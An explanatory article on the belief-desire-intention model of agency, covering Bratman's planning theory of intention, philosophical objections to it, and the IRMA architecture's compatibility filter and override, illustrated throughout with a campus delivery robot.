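# The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency and the Coupling of Intentions to the Rest of the Agent

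## What beliefs, desires and intentions are, and what coupling means

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model is an account of how an agent with limited time decides what to do, given what it takes to be true and what it wants. Its distinctive part is the intention, a commitment to an action or an end that resists reconsideration and guides the agent's later reasoning. The philosopher Michael Bratman developed the idea for human beings in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which treats intentions as elements of partial plans that feed into further reasoning. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned the theory into an outline design for artificial agents. Georgeff, Pell and colleagues report in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency* that by the end of the 1990s engineers had applied BDI systems to fault diagnosis on the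 space shuttle, factory control and business process management.

### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot delivers parcels around a university. It is carrying a box of reagents due at the chemistry building at three o'clock, and it has decided to take the east corridor. Halfway there, it receives one message that builders have blocked the corridor and another that a more urgent parcel, medicine for the campus clinic, is waiting at the library, in the opposite direction.

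The robot's *beliefs* are what it takes to be true of the world, itself and others, for example that the east corridor is open (until the first message arrives), that its battery is at 60 per cent, and that the chemist is in her office. Some of them may be false. Its *desires* are states of affairs that it is drawn to. They can conflict, since the robot cannot always deliver every parcel promptly and keep its battery full. A *goal* is a state of affairs that the robot has adopted as something to bring about, in this case the chemist having the reagents. An *intention* adds commitment, which means that the robot does not keep reconsidering whether to go on. It can be committed both to an end, such as delivering by three, and to a means, such as taking the east corridor.

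Rao and Georgeff (1995), who did much to formalise the model, describe beliefs, desires and intentions as the agent's informational, motivational and deliberative states. Some authors use "desire" more loosely. Agiollo and Omicini's (2025) survey, *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, counts goals, preferences and values all as desires, while Georgeff and colleagues treat "desire" and "goal" as near-synonyms. Most authors agree that an agent's desires may contradict each other but its intentions should not.

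Intentions form structures called *plans*. The robot's plan is to take the east corridor, hand over the box and then recharge at the dock in the chemistry building. The plan leaves much open, such as which lift to use. The *plan library* is separate from the plan. It is the stock of recipes for action that the robot knows, whether or not it has adopted them. The library contains a recipe for reaching chemistry across the courtyard, but that recipe is not part of the robot's plan today. Bratman and colleagues suggest that the library is a subset of the agent's beliefs, those about which actions would achieve which effects under which conditions. They reserve "plan" for what the agent has adopted.

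The two messages call for different kinds of thinking. With the corridor blocked, the robot still intends to deliver the reagents and has to find another way to do it. Working out how to achieve what one already intends is *means-end reasoning*, and the courtyard recipe may quickly provide an answer. After the message about the medicine, the robot could still deliver the reagents on time, but perhaps it should not. Weighing the clinic's parcel against the chemist's and choosing one is *deliberation*.

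*Intention reconsideration in theory and practice*, by Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, describes a simulated robot called Milou that had to do both means-end reasoning and deliberation. Milou fetches potato crisps from two production rooms in a food factory and takes them to a laboratory for testing. It set off for room A and found the main door closed. Its navigation software first did means-end reasoning and produced a route through a second door, at the end of a narrow, cluttered corridor. The software scored each route's adequacy between 0 and 1, and this one scored only 0.2. The low score prompted a separate BDI component to deliberate about the errands themselves, and it sent Milou to room B first.

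### Why the robot cannot weigh everything

One argument against intentions is that a fully rational robot would not need them. At every instant, it would list all the actions open to it, compute which has the highest expected value given its beliefs and desires, and do that one. It would make the detour for the urgent parcel if that action had the highest expected value.

But the calculation takes time. A robot with ten parcels can deliver them in 3,628,800 different orders. While it compares these orders, the builders finish, the chemist goes home and the battery runs down. Bratman and colleagues pointed out that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine the assumptions behind its deliberation. They found little help in either research tradition available to them. Decision theory took the list of alternatives as given and modelled an agent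 that could evaluate them all. AI planning programs did construct the alternatives, but most assumed that the world would not change until the plan was ready.

Parsons and colleagues formalize this simply. The agent's internal state, *l*, is a pair consisting of its current beliefs and its current intentions. A control function *M* takes *l* and returns either *d* (deliberate) or *a* (act). If *M* returns *d*, the agent spends the next step working out a possibly new set of intentions; if *a*, it spends the step carrying out the ones it has. Only deliberation can change an intention in this model. An agent whose *M* always returns *d* never acts, while one whose *M* always returns *a* can circle forever outside a closed door, as Milou does in a case the paper mentions.

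So the agent needs to make some decisions and keep to them for a while. Georgeff and colleagues place this policy between the extremes of classical decision theory, on which the agent should replan at every change, and conventional software, which carries on regardless of changes. Commitment reduces how much the agent has to think, but the agent will sometimes stick to a plan it would have dropped if it had reconsidered.

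### Reconsideration and revision

When the message about the medicine arrives, the robot may do two things that are easy to confuse. *Reconsideration* means reopening a settled intention to deliberation, whatever the result. *Revision* means changing the remaining intentions and plans to fit once one of them has changed. The philosopher Fabrizio Cariani insists on this distinction in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*. Cariani imagines someone who has bought train tickets and booked a hotel for a trip to New York to see a Broadway musical, when a favourite artist announces a concert near Washington on the same dates. Reconsideration concerns whether to think again about New York. If the traveller does so and chooses the concert, revision follows, and the traveller must give up the hotel booking and train reservation and resell the theatre tickets.

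The robot could reconsider its intentions without revising them. It compares the medicine with the reagents, finds that another robot is already near the library, and drives on to chemistry, losing only the time the comparison took. It could also revise its intentions with hardly any reconsideration. The blocked corridor makes one intention impossible to carry out, so the robot drops it and repairs the route without checking whether the delivery is still worth making.

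A rule for reconsidering intentions has to take little computation, since its purpose is to save deliberation, while a method of revising them has to be thorough enough to find everything that the change has upset. *GROVE*, Leask's doctoral thesis on intention revision, names two kinds of consistency that an agent revises its intentions to maintain, between intentions and beliefs and among the intentions themselves. It adds that a rational agent must also consider how good the resulting intentions are, which means that revision involves some weighing of options. If the robot can repair its afternoon plans in five ways, for example, it has to choose one. Reconsidering and revising will therefore be harder to separate in a working system than in the definitions.

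### Three forms of coupling

*Coupling*, as used here, is the degree to which changing one part of an agent forces changes in the others. The phrase "coupling problem" describes the difficulties that can result. It does not appear to be an established term in the BDI literature, but BDI researchers know these difficulties by other names. The robot example illustrates three forms of them.

**The robot's intentions limit which options it considers.** Fetching the medicine now is incompatible with reaching chemistry by three. An agent like the one Bratman and colleagues describe would therefore discard the option by default, without weighing it, unless it triggered an override set up for such cases. If the robot gives up the three o'clock delivery for some unrelated reason, it can then consider the trip to the library, even though nothing about the library or the medicine has changed.

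**Other plans and beliefs depend on the robot carrying out its intention.** Because it intends to be in chemistry at three, the robot believes it will be there, so it has arranged to recharge at the chemistry dock and then collect a parcel from the physicist next door. If it turns back for the medicine, the belief and both arrangements may no longer hold. If it dropped the delivery but kept the belief, it would go on making arrangements that require it to be in chemistry, even though it won't be there.

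Intentions also depend on beliefs. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (Van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) presents a logic that represents the assumptions behind an intention as preconditions of the intended action. An agent's beliefs and intentions are coherent as long as it can perform the intended actions with those preconditions holding. "The east corridor is open" is such a precondition. When the robot learns that it is false, its beliefs and intentions no longer cohere, and it has to revise some of them.

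**The robot's program stores the goal only as part of the running plan.** Braubach and Pokahr's *Representing Long-Term and Interest BDI Goals* describes this problem in the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), an early framework for building BDI agents, and in the agent programming language AgentSpeak(L). In both, a goal is an event that triggers a suitable plan. A running plan normally creates the event by calling for a subgoal, and the system records it only inside the intention to which that plan belongs. If one plan fails, the system can try another for the same goal, so the robot may still be able to deliver the reagents when the corridor is blocked. But if the courtyard is shut too, no plan applies, and the system removes the event and with it the goal of getting the reagents to the chemist. When the corridor reopens an hour later, the robot has no record that the box in its tray needs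 to be delivered. Cancelling the delivery is also awkward, because there is no separate goal to delete.

*Toward Campus Mail Delivery Using BDI* (Onyedinma, Gavigan and Esfandiari, 2020) describes a prototype mail robot built for the tunnels under Carleton University in Ottawa and programmed in a dialect of AgentSpeak. Its top-level goal is to deliver the mail. The plans for reaching the sender and picking up the mail each end by posting that goal again, because the mail is still undelivered. When the battery is at 25 per cent or below, another plan replaces the current destination with the docking station, drives the robot there and posts the delivery goal again. Without that last step, the goal would lapse once the robot reached the dock, with the mail still undelivered. The arrangement works, but the programmer has to remember to repost the delivery goal in every plan that might interrupt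 a delivery.

Intentions exist partly to provide the first two forms of coupling, so not all coupling is a defect. A robot whose intentions ruled out no options would again have to compare millions of delivery orders, and one that could never count on its own future deliveries could not arrange to recharge at the end of one. It remains an open question how many options an intention should exclude, how readily exceptions should be allowed, and how many later arrangements should depend on a single commitment.

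The third form is a design choice that the theory does not require. In the 1988 design, an agent that abandons a plan may still have the larger intention that the plan served, or the desire that led to it. Either can start new reasoning, but only if the agent records it separately from the plan. Georgeff similarly argues that a traveller who misses a train recovers because he remembers where he wanted to go, whereas ordinary software runs each task "without any memory of why". Designers have had reasons to omit this separate record. PRS concentrates on finding means to ends, and a goal that lasts only as long as its plans may be enough for short tasks that begin at once. Braubach and Pokahr want explicit goals because they have longer tasks in mind, including ones for which the agent has no suitable plan yet.

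### Three senses of BDI

Whether an agent has this third problem depends on what "BDI agent" means. Agiollo and Omicini distinguish philosophical, logical and software senses of the term, as do Braubach and Pokahr. The meaning of "goal" also changes between these senses.

As a philosophical theory, BDI is Bratman's account of human beings as planners. Desires in it can be vague and can conflict, and the agent commits to some of them. As a family of logics, BDI states exactly how the attitudes relate over time. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, as Braubach and Pokahr present it, goals replace desires. The logic models beliefs as the set of worlds the agent considers possible and goals as a subset of those worlds, so goals, unlike desires, are neither vague nor in conflict. As a way of building software, BDI is a set of data structures and a loop that runs over them, and in PRS and AgentSpeak(L)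 a goal is only the passing event described above.

People judge beliefs, desires and intentions by different standards. Philosophers still dispute whether intentions are a distinct kind of mental state or just complex combinations of beliefs and desires. Cariani thinks the answer matters little to engineers, who have enough reason to represent intentions separately in a program if they serve a different function there from desires.

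Martha Pollack, one of the designers of the 1988 architecture, divides the field a little differently in her contribution to Georgeff and colleagues. She distinguishes models that use the concepts of belief, desire and intention, models that also incorporate Bratman's claim that intentions focus an agent's reasoning by keeping conflicting options out of it, and PRS, which is a programming environment. A researcher can use the concepts and reject the claim, and can write a PRS program that follows the claim or ignores it, because PRS lets the designer decide how beliefs, desires and intentions affect the program's reasoning. A delivery robot that forgot its parcel would therefore be poor evidence against Bratman, whose own argument began by asking why people form plans at all when they could simply decide what to do as each moment arrives.

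## Bratman's planning theory of intention

Bratman started by asking why people plan, which was unusual because the standard approach to intention began with action in the present. When someone raises her arm to signal for a cab, she wants to signal for one and believes that raising her arm will do it. One might then say that her intention is only the right kind of connection between that desire, that belief and the movement of her arm. Bratman calls this a "glue theory" in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, a 1992 paper that summarises his book and revises part of it. On such a theory there is no separate state of intending, only desires, beliefs, actions and the relations between them.

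### From present action to future intention

Donald Davidson gave the best-known version of this view in 1963, but later found a problem with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but hasn't opened the book yet, so there is no action for the desire and the belief to explain. By 1978 Davidson had concluded that such an intention is an unconditional judgement that the action is desirable, made in light of the agent's current beliefs.

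Others tried to define intention using only desire and belief. Robert Audi proposed in 1973 that to intend to do something is, roughly, to believe that one will do it and to want to. Wayne Davis objected with a case in which someone has pushed John out of a helicopter above a trout pond. John expects to scare away the fish when he hits the water, and he wants to scare them because his arch-enemy is fishing there, but he doesn't intend to scare them. Davis therefore required the belief to rest on the desire, so that a person who intends to do something expects to do it because she wants to.

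Bratman objected that Davidson's view of intentions as judgements about options fails when two options are equally good. People can pick one of them. But if an intention were a judgement that one option is better than the other, nobody who knew that they were equal could pick either. If the judgement is only that the option is no worse, the agent could form both intentions at once, even knowing that they could not do both. Bratman thought Davidson had gone wrong by neglecting what intentions about the future do.

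Bratman argues that intention is distinct from desire because it plays a different role in reasoning and action. A man may want more than anything to fly home on Sunday and still be making up his mind. Once he intends to fly home, he starts working out how to get to the airport, he stops asking himself whether to go, and when Sunday comes he normally goes. Even the strongest desire does not guarantee any of this. In his 1987 book, Bratman describes intentions as pro-attitudes (favourable attitudes towards doing something, which also include desires) that control conduct, tend to persist without reconsideration, and feed into means-end reasoning.

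Bratman argues that people need an attitude that plays this role partly because deliberation takes time and effort. By deciding in advance, a person can think a choice through calmly and then act on that decision when hurried. People also have to coordinate with each other and with themselves at other times. The man's wife can arrange to meet his flight only if he has settled which day he is coming.

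### What plans demand and what intentions do

The flight on Sunday is part of a larger plan, most of which is still undecided. Bratman argues that this places two demands on the traveller.

*Consistency* requires that an agent's plans can all be carried out together in the world as he believes it to be. If he knows that spending Sunday afternoon with an old friend clashes with taking the afternoon limousine to the airport, he may still want to do both, but he violates consistency if he intends both. The requirement holds because plans that cannot all succeed are useless for coordination.

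*Means-end coherence* requires him to fill in the plan in time. If he intends to fly, believes that he must now settle how to reach the airport, and has not done so, he is incoherent. His sub-plans need only be as detailed as he believes they must be by now, so on Wednesday he can leave the question of transport open.

The two roles of prior intentions in reasoning follow from these demands. Because of means-end coherence, the intention to fly poses the problem of how to get to the airport, which makes options such as the limousine, the bus and a cab relevant. Because of consistency, the intention to see the friend filters out the limousine before the traveller compares prices. He then chooses between the bus and the cab by weighing speed and convenience against cost, as on the desire-belief view.

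Desires and beliefs still play their usual role, but within a framework set by earlier intentions. Bratman says these intentions provide "framework reasons", which help determine which options the agent weighs without adding weight to any of them. Any authority these reasons have comes from the fact that planning, on the whole, helps people get what they rationally want.

A third demand, *stability*, protects the other two. If the traveller reconsidered the Sunday flight every hour, his wife could not rely on it and he would gain nothing from having decided early. For Bratman, resistance to reconsideration is part of what makes a state an intention. This resistance is a default, so the traveller may still change his mind if relevant circumstances change.

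### The two bombers

A planning agent will foresee many results of its plan that it is not trying to produce. Bratman's example, which Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces from the book, is two wartime airmen who both aim to weaken the enemy by dropping bombs. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, kill the children in it and so terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows that the bombs will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside, but after much worry he has concluded that destroying the plant is worth it.

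Both men expect the children to die. Common sense holds that only Terror Bomber intends their deaths, and the roles of intention explain why. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children. If he learns that the school has moved its lessons to the afternoon, he will move the raid, and he will reject any other operation that would prompt the enemy to evacuate the school first. Strategic Bomber doesn't have to work out how to kill the children and has no reason to reject such an operation, and he would not have to change his plan if the children left the night before.

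The example limits how much an intention commits the agent to. If agents had to intend everything they foresaw, they would have to protect the side effects of their plans as they protect their ends, and each new prediction would rule out further options. (Logicians later found it hard to build this limit into formal theories of intention.)

Strategic Bomber seems to have chosen the whole package, including the deaths, so it is puzzling that he does not intend them. *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation* (Rozeboom, 2015) reconstructs Bratman's solution. A deliberating agent builds a scenario for each option, including its means and side effects, and chooses between whole scenarios. An agent who dismissed the drawbacks one by one without weighing them together would be deliberating badly. But an agent may not intend every part of the chosen scenario, because intending some parts may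 conflict with the agent's personal policies, such as a policy against ever setting out to kill children.

Rozeboom finds two gaps in this argument. First, Bratman has not shown that Strategic Bomber's choice must cover the whole scenario, since the bomber could face up to all the costs merely by believing that the scenario will come about. Second, an agent with no relevant policy would have no reason to leave the side effects out of its intention, yet people ordinarily leave them out with or without a policy. Rozeboom proposes that a person still considering an action already has a provisional intention to do it for a certain end if she decides to do it. When she decides, she accepts the costs too, but her intention concerns the action and the end she had assigned to it. This changes Bratman's account of how people reach their intentions but not his verdict on the bombers.

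Di Nucci, in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, objects that the example leaves the airmen's beliefs unclear. If they agree about what each raid would achieve, it is unclear why Terror Bomber sets out to kill the children, and that choice might by itself explain why he seems the worse man. Di Nucci's target is the doctrine of double effect, the principle that one may sometimes knowingly cause a harm that one may not intend. Bratman said he was mainly interested in the psychology, and the psychological contrast still holds, because the two men would respond differently to news of an evacuation whatever the reasons for their choices.

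### When an agent should not think again

Because intentions are stable, it will often be reasonable for an agent to act on an earlier intention even though she would reasonably have dropped it if she had stopped to reconsider. Bratman places this uncomfortable consequence at the centre of his theory.

Only some new beliefs raise the question of whether to reconsider an intention. A person who discovers that she cannot do what she intended has to reconsider, because she cannot rationally intend what she believes to be impossible. If she discovers another reason in favour of her plan, she normally has nothing to reconsider. The hard cases lie between these. Bratman imagines that he has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he can afford them. In another version, he learns on the way that a string quartet is also playing.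 He calls such news a *prima facie trigger*, something that on its face gives a reason to reconsider.

Davidson holds that an intention is "like an interim report" on what now seems best, and that there is no general reason to act on the report once its assumptions have turned out wrong. Bratman replies that reconsidering takes time, and takes more as the agent makes further plans around the intention. Someone who has planned to go to the theatre may have arranged dinner nearby and a lift home. To reconsider properly, she has to check every alternative against those arrangements and work out how to carry it out. Intentions therefore become more stable as more plans depend on them, even if the original reasons for them are no stronger.

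Suppose that reconsidering would lead her to switch to the quartet. She should reconsider only if the benefit of switching outweighs the trouble of reconsidering. Otherwise she does well to go to the play, even though someone deciding at the theatre door without a prior plan would be right to choose the quartet.

But she cannot work this out each time, because doing so would take about as much effort as the reconsideration it was meant to save. People mostly rely on habits, such as noticing certain problems and ignoring others. Bratman therefore assesses the habits instead of each occasion separately. A habit of reconsideration is reasonable if its expected long-run effect on the satisfaction of the agent's rational desires exceeds some appropriate threshold. If a reasonable habit leads her not to reconsider, then not reconsidering is reasonable. Acting on the original decision is then reasonable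 too, provided that the decision itself was. This account is *two-tier consequentialist* because consequences justify the habit, which in turn justifies what she does on each occasion.

Assessments at different tiers can differ, because a habit can be worth having even if it sometimes leaves the agent worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred triggers arrive in a year, that the agent loses one unit each time it reconsiders, and that in ten cases reconsidering would lead to a switch worth five units. An agent that always reconsidered would gain 50 units and lose 100. One that never did would gain and lose nothing. An agent whose habit picked out six of the ten good cases, with four false alarms, would gain 30 and lose 10. That habit is well worth having, and Bratman counts the agent as reasonable even in the four cases where it keeps a plan it would have done better to reconsider.

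He adds that saving thought is only part of what makes a habit good. If a friend knows that you rarely go back on a lunch appointment, she will be more willing to make one and to go out of her way to keep it. Someone starting to write a book can justify the early sacrifices more easily if he knows he will not give up at every passing doubt. So it can be useful to be more stubborn than the effort of deliberation alone would justify.

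### The toxin and the artificial planner

Two-tier theories face an objection that J. J. C. Smart raised against rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules whose general observance has the best consequences. Someone might accept a rule of keeping promises because of its consequences, yet see that breaking a promise made to a person dying on a desert island would have better consequences. Smart called keeping the promise anyway "superstitious rule-worship". Bratman's agent may face the same difficulty when she has a habit of carrying on with her plans but it is obvious to her that she would gain by changing course, even allowing for the time and effort of thinking about it.

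Bratman could have answered that every good habit makes an exception for obvious cases, which is close to what he assumed in the book. By 1992 he no longer thought that the consequences would always favour such a habit, so he restricted the theory to let habits settle only the cases that are not obvious. If it is obvious to an agent that reconsidering is worth it, and she has no special reason to distrust her judgement, she must reconsider, just as she must when she learns that her plan is impossible.

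This restriction determines Bratman's view of a puzzle invented by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin will make you ill but not kill you. In the version that Bratman discusses, from Edward McClennen, a machine also tests at midnight whether you would really drink it. You are paid, or not, in the morning, so by the afternoon drinking can only make you sick. If you would realize this and decide not to drink, the machine will detect that and you will get nothing.

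McClennen recommends being a "resolute chooser", who forms the intention and then drinks the toxin because the general policy of sticking to such intentions is beneficial. He argues that Bratman ought to agree, since the case is one of coordination between a person tonight and the same person tomorrow, and Bratman counts the benefits of coordination in a habit's favour. Bratman grants the point about coordination but still refuses to drink, because in the afternoon drinking is obviously pointless and the habit no longer applies. His agent misses out on the million dollars but never has to follow a policy when the case against it is overwhelming.

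He then suggests that the designer of an artificial planner need not accept the restriction. Smart's objection applies to *reflective* agents, who want a justification both for the rules they accept and for each thing they do. A designer compares strategies of reconsideration by their long-run results and builds the best into the machine (in the 1988 design, as the mechanism that lets an excluded option back in). Because the designer considers consequences only when choosing a strategy, he doesn't have to defend the strategy by its consequences and then disregard consequences in a single case. He should include an exception for obvious cases if the best strategy has one, and make the machine resolute over any range of cases where resolute choice does better.

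Bratman calls this a conjecture, and it depends on the designer justifying the strategy while the machine only carries it out. A machine that asked what justified its own strategies would be a reflective agent in his sense, and Smart's objection would apply to it as it does to a person. On this conjecture, how stubborn a simpler planner should be is a question to settle by measurement.

### Reduction to desire and belief

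The oldest objection is that Bratman describes a real pattern of behaviour but does not show that producing it requires a third attitude besides belief and desire. An intention might instead be a combination of desires and beliefs that produces the same behaviour. David Velleman proposed in 1989 that an intention is an expectation that tends to fulfil itself, and that the agent has it because he wants it to come true. The agent then acts as he expects to because he has a general desire to understand what he is doing. Bratman objected that this desire would give people a motive to fulfil far too many of their expectations. A person who expects to trip over a step would have the same motive to trip as to carry out a plan.

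Michael Ridge built stability into the belief-desire complex. On his account, someone who intends to do a thing wants to do it more than anything incompatible with it, and also wants not to deliberate about it further unless new information turns up. Richard Holton replied to the reductionists by pointing to resolutions, which people make to hold out against temptation they expect later. If people always act on their strongest desire, a smoker who has resolved to quit can refuse a cigarette at the height of the craving only if some other desire is stronger. Holton thinks that beliefs and desires cannot explain how people hold out, and that an explanation must include their intentions and the willpower they use to keep them.

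Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, gives the most exact of these reductions. An agent intends some outcome if:

1. the agent desires the outcome;
2. the agent believes that a certain situation will arise, and that behaving in a certain way in it would make the outcome more likely; and
3. on coming to believe that the situation had arisen, the agent would start to behave in that way because of this desire and belief, without further practical reasoning.

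The strength of the motivation to act is the strength of the desire multiplied by how much the behaviour would raise the probability of the outcome. The third condition excludes someone who wants a thing and knows how to get it but has not yet connected the two. Sinhababu claims that this account explains all three of Bratman's marks of intention (control of conduct, resistance to reconsideration and input to further reasoning) wherever they really occur. He relies on the familiar facts that desire motivates people, directs their attention, and grows stronger when they vividly imagine its object. For example, someone locked out of her house suddenly thinks hard about how to get in without a key, using premises she believed all along.

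Much of what Bratman attributed to commitment reappears in Sinhababu's third condition, since an agent who will act without further reasoning has in effect settled the matter. But the condition does not guarantee that the agent will resist reconsidering in the meantime. That resistance has to come from how human desires happen to behave. Sinhababu accepts that his account describes human psychology and that other creatures might have intentions of a different kind, citing Bratman for the point that artificial agents could have intentions not composed of beliefs and desires. If the reduction succeeds, it therefore explains what human intentions consist of, but does not show that agents could do without something that plays their role.

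### Bootstrapping

Another group of objections concerns the authority of intentions. Suppose the traveller has slightly better reason to take the bus than the cab, but irrationally decides on the cab. If intending to take the cab is itself a reason to take it, he could now have better reason to take the cab simply because he decided to. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*.

Bratman's framework reasons were meant to avoid bootstrapping. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thought that treating an intention as one more reason for the act would be too strong, because it would allow bootstrapping, and also too weak, because means-end coherence is a strict demand. A person who intends to fly and sees that he must book a ticket today is incoherent if he neither books nor gives up the trip, even if he weighed his intention against other considerations and judged that they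 slightly outweighed it.

The two-tier structure raises the worry again. There are good practical reasons for having stable intentions in general. If those reasons also apply to each act that the habit produces, then the habit gives the traveller a reason to take the cab after all. If they do not, the agent has good reason to be the kind of person who sometimes acts irrationally. In 1987 Bratman in effect accepted the second option and tried to make it less strange by distinguishing the point of view internal to the agent's deliberation from the external one from which we assess her habits.

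Bratman later adopted a different answer, from John Broome, which gives the demands *wide scope*. On this reading, it is irrational to intend an end, believe that one must intend a certain means to achieve it, and yet not intend that means. The demand does not specify which of the three the agent should change. The traveller who sees that he must book can either book or give up the flight. His intention to take the flight therefore creates no reason to book, which avoids bootstrapping. He also came to hold that consistency and coherence have a value beyond their usefulness, as part of governing oneself.

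Giving the coherence requirement wide scope answers the bootstrapping objection but somewhat weakens commitment. An agent could satisfy the requirement while dropping every end as soon as the means became tiresome. Bratman's theory discourages this through a separate demand for stability, which concerns how intentions persist over time and so needs its own defence. Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny go further and call the supposed demands of coherence a myth. On their view, there are only reasons for and against particular actions, and a person who intends an end but not the means has usually failed to respond to one of those reasons. Philosophers still dispute whether Bratman's later answer succeeds.

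### Cognitivism

*Cognitivists* offer a rival explanation of the demands on intention, based on the claim that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. Their evidence is that people usually express an intention by saying "I am going to do it", and that "I intend to do it, but I might not" sounds odd. If the claim is right, demands on belief might explain the demands on intention. Beliefs ought to be consistent, and two intentions that cannot both succeed would involve beliefs that cannot both be true, given what else the agent believes.

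The cognitivist needs a further step to explain means-end coherence. If I intend to fly on Sunday, I believe that I will fly. I also believe that I will fly only if I book. It follows that I will book, and if I don't believe that, I have failed to draw an obvious and practically important conclusion. This argument is attractive because it explains why the demand is strict without appealing to the usefulness of planning. Bratman replies that the conclusion is only a belief. I could repair my beliefs by becoming convinced that I will book, without intending to, and I would still be means-end incoherent. The cognitivist therefore has to explain why coherence requires the intention to book and not just the belief that I will.

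Bratman has also used the bomber cases against cognitivism. Strategic Bomber believes that he will kill the children just as firmly as Terror Bomber does, so if intending were just having this belief, he would intend their deaths. Few cognitivists hold so simple a view, and most add that the belief must guide or motivate the action, but this added requirement then has to explain why only Terror Bomber intends the deaths.

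Paul Grice said that if deciding is a way of coming to believe, it is "licensed wishful thinking". Normally we should form a belief about the future only when we have evidence for it, and a person who decides to fly on Sunday has not discovered evidence that he will. Gilbert Harman answers that the belief is legitimate when the agent knows that forming it will help to make it true, because he then has evidence for the belief as soon as he forms it. Critics reply that this would also license someone with no evidence that he can leap a chasm to believe that he can, on the ground that confidence will get him across.

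Some intentions also seem to lack the belief that one will act as intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who intends to post his bills on the way to work but, knowing he is forgetful, does not believe that he will. A cognitivist can say that he intends only to try, but someone that forgetful may not even expect to try. The case better fits a weaker version of cognitivism, on which intending to do something makes one more confident of doing it than one would otherwise be.

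Bratman requires only that the man's intention be consistent with his beliefs, so he can intend to post the bills as long as he does not think it impossible. The intention still leaves him with problems to solve, such as how to remind himself, and still rules out a route to work that passes no postbox. But it does not justify assuming that the bills are paid when he plans the rest of the week. The delivery robot made the same kind of assumption when it arranged to recharge at the chemistry dock because it intended to be there. That arrangement was sound only to the extent that the robot could rely on itself to arrive.

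## The IRMA architecture, its filter and its override

Bratman left it to the designer to decide how stubborn an artificial planner should be, and the 1988 design includes a component for setting this. Bratman and colleagues did not name the design, but by 1990, as Cariani notes, researchers were calling it IRMA, for Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture. It is a block diagram with a commentary. It specifies the agent's stores of information, the processes that use them and what passes between them, but leaves the algorithms to whoever builds the agent.

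### Stores and processes

The stores hold the agent's beliefs, its desires, its plan library and its intentions, which are structured into plans. Four processes do the practical reasoning.

The *means-end reasoner* takes each partly completed plan and proposes ways to fill it in. It may run at any time, but it must run once any further delay in choosing a means would make the agent incoherent. It can propose several options for one end. If an agent intends to read a certain book today, the reasoner might propose both going to the library and going to the bookshop.

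The *opportunity analyser* proposes other options when the agent perceives a change in its surroundings, which may be a threat or a chance to satisfy a desire. These options are not means to anything the agent already intends.

Every option then goes through the *filtering process*, which has two components that run in parallel. The *compatibility filter* checks the option against the agent's existing plans. The *filter override mechanism* holds the conditions under which the agent should consider an option that conflicts with those plans. Options that get through reach the *deliberation process*, which weighs competing options and produces intentions. These join the agent's plans, usually with details missing that the means-end reasoner must then work on.

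To reduce the computation the compatibility filter needs, the paper suggests checking only some kinds of conflict. For example, the filter could reject an option only if its time and place conflict with those of an action the agent already intends. For an important class of cases, an algorithm can do this in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The paper also suggests accepting a filter that makes mistakes. A "leaky" filter lets through some incompatible options, while a "clogged" one blocks some compatible ones. A leaky filter leads to some needless deliberation, and a clogged one can make the agent miss an opportunity that would not have disturbed its plans.

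How much the filter removes also depends on how detailed the plans are. Someone who plans to spend all her cash at lunch cannot consistently plan to buy a book with cash, but she can plan to buy the book and leave the method of payment open, because she may use a credit card. A planner that fills in details early will therefore exclude more options than one that waits.

### The medicine goes through the filter

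When the delivery robot learns about the medicine at the library, its beliefs change, and the opportunity analyser proposes fetching the medicine now. The trip would take up the time in which the robot intends to reach chemistry, so the option fails the compatibility filter.

Suppose, however, that the designer has included the condition "the parcel is medical" in the override mechanism. The medicine meets this condition, so the robot reconsiders its intention to deliver the reagents by three. Its other plans stay as they are for now. The robot weighs the medicine against the reagents and may still favour the reagents, because an override only puts an option up for deliberation. If the medicine wins, the robot adopts the intention to fetch it, and the means-end reasoner starts looking for a route to the library.

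When the corridor is blocked, by contrast, the means-end reasoner proposes the courtyard and perhaps a tunnel. Both are compatible with arriving by three, so they pass the filter, and deliberation chooses between them without needing an override.

### Five situations

Bratman and colleagues distinguish five situations that can arise when an option reaches the compatibility filter. In Situations 1 and 2, the option fails the filter but triggers an override, so the agent deliberates. It changes its plan in Situation 1 and keeps it in Situation 2. In Situations 3 and 4, the option fails the filter and triggers no override, so the agent carries on without deliberating. An observer who knew the agent's beliefs and desires could still work out that, had it deliberated, the agent would have kept its plan in Situation 3 and changed it in Situation 4. In Situation 5, the option passes the filter and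 the agent deliberates about it.

A change of plan can be an improvement and still not be worth the effort of deliberating, so the paper divides two of the situations. The improvement outweighs that effort in 1a but not in 1b. Deliberation would have been worth the effort in 4a but not in 4b.

Suppose, for example, that delivering the reagents by three o'clock is worth 10 units and that deliberating about an alternative reduces what the robot gains by 3. On different days, one of three other errands comes up, all incompatible with reaching chemistry by three o'clock. Delivering the medicine is worth 18, a bundle of exam papers 12 and a box of stationery 7. If the robot deliberates, it gets the value of the better of the two errands minus 3. If it does not, it gets 10.

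| New errand (illustrative value) | Override triggered | Override not triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine (18) | 18 − 3 = 15 (Situation 1a) | 10 (Situation 4a) |
| Exam papers (12) | 12 − 3 = 9 (Situation 1b) | 10 (Situation 4b) |
| Stationery (7) | 10 − 3 = 7 (Situation 2) | 10 (Situation 3) |

For Situation 5, suppose a parcel for the porter at chemistry is waiting beside the robot's route. Delivering it is worth 4 units, and the robot can carry it along with the reagents. The option passes the filter, and if considering it uses up 1 unit, the robot ends up with 13.

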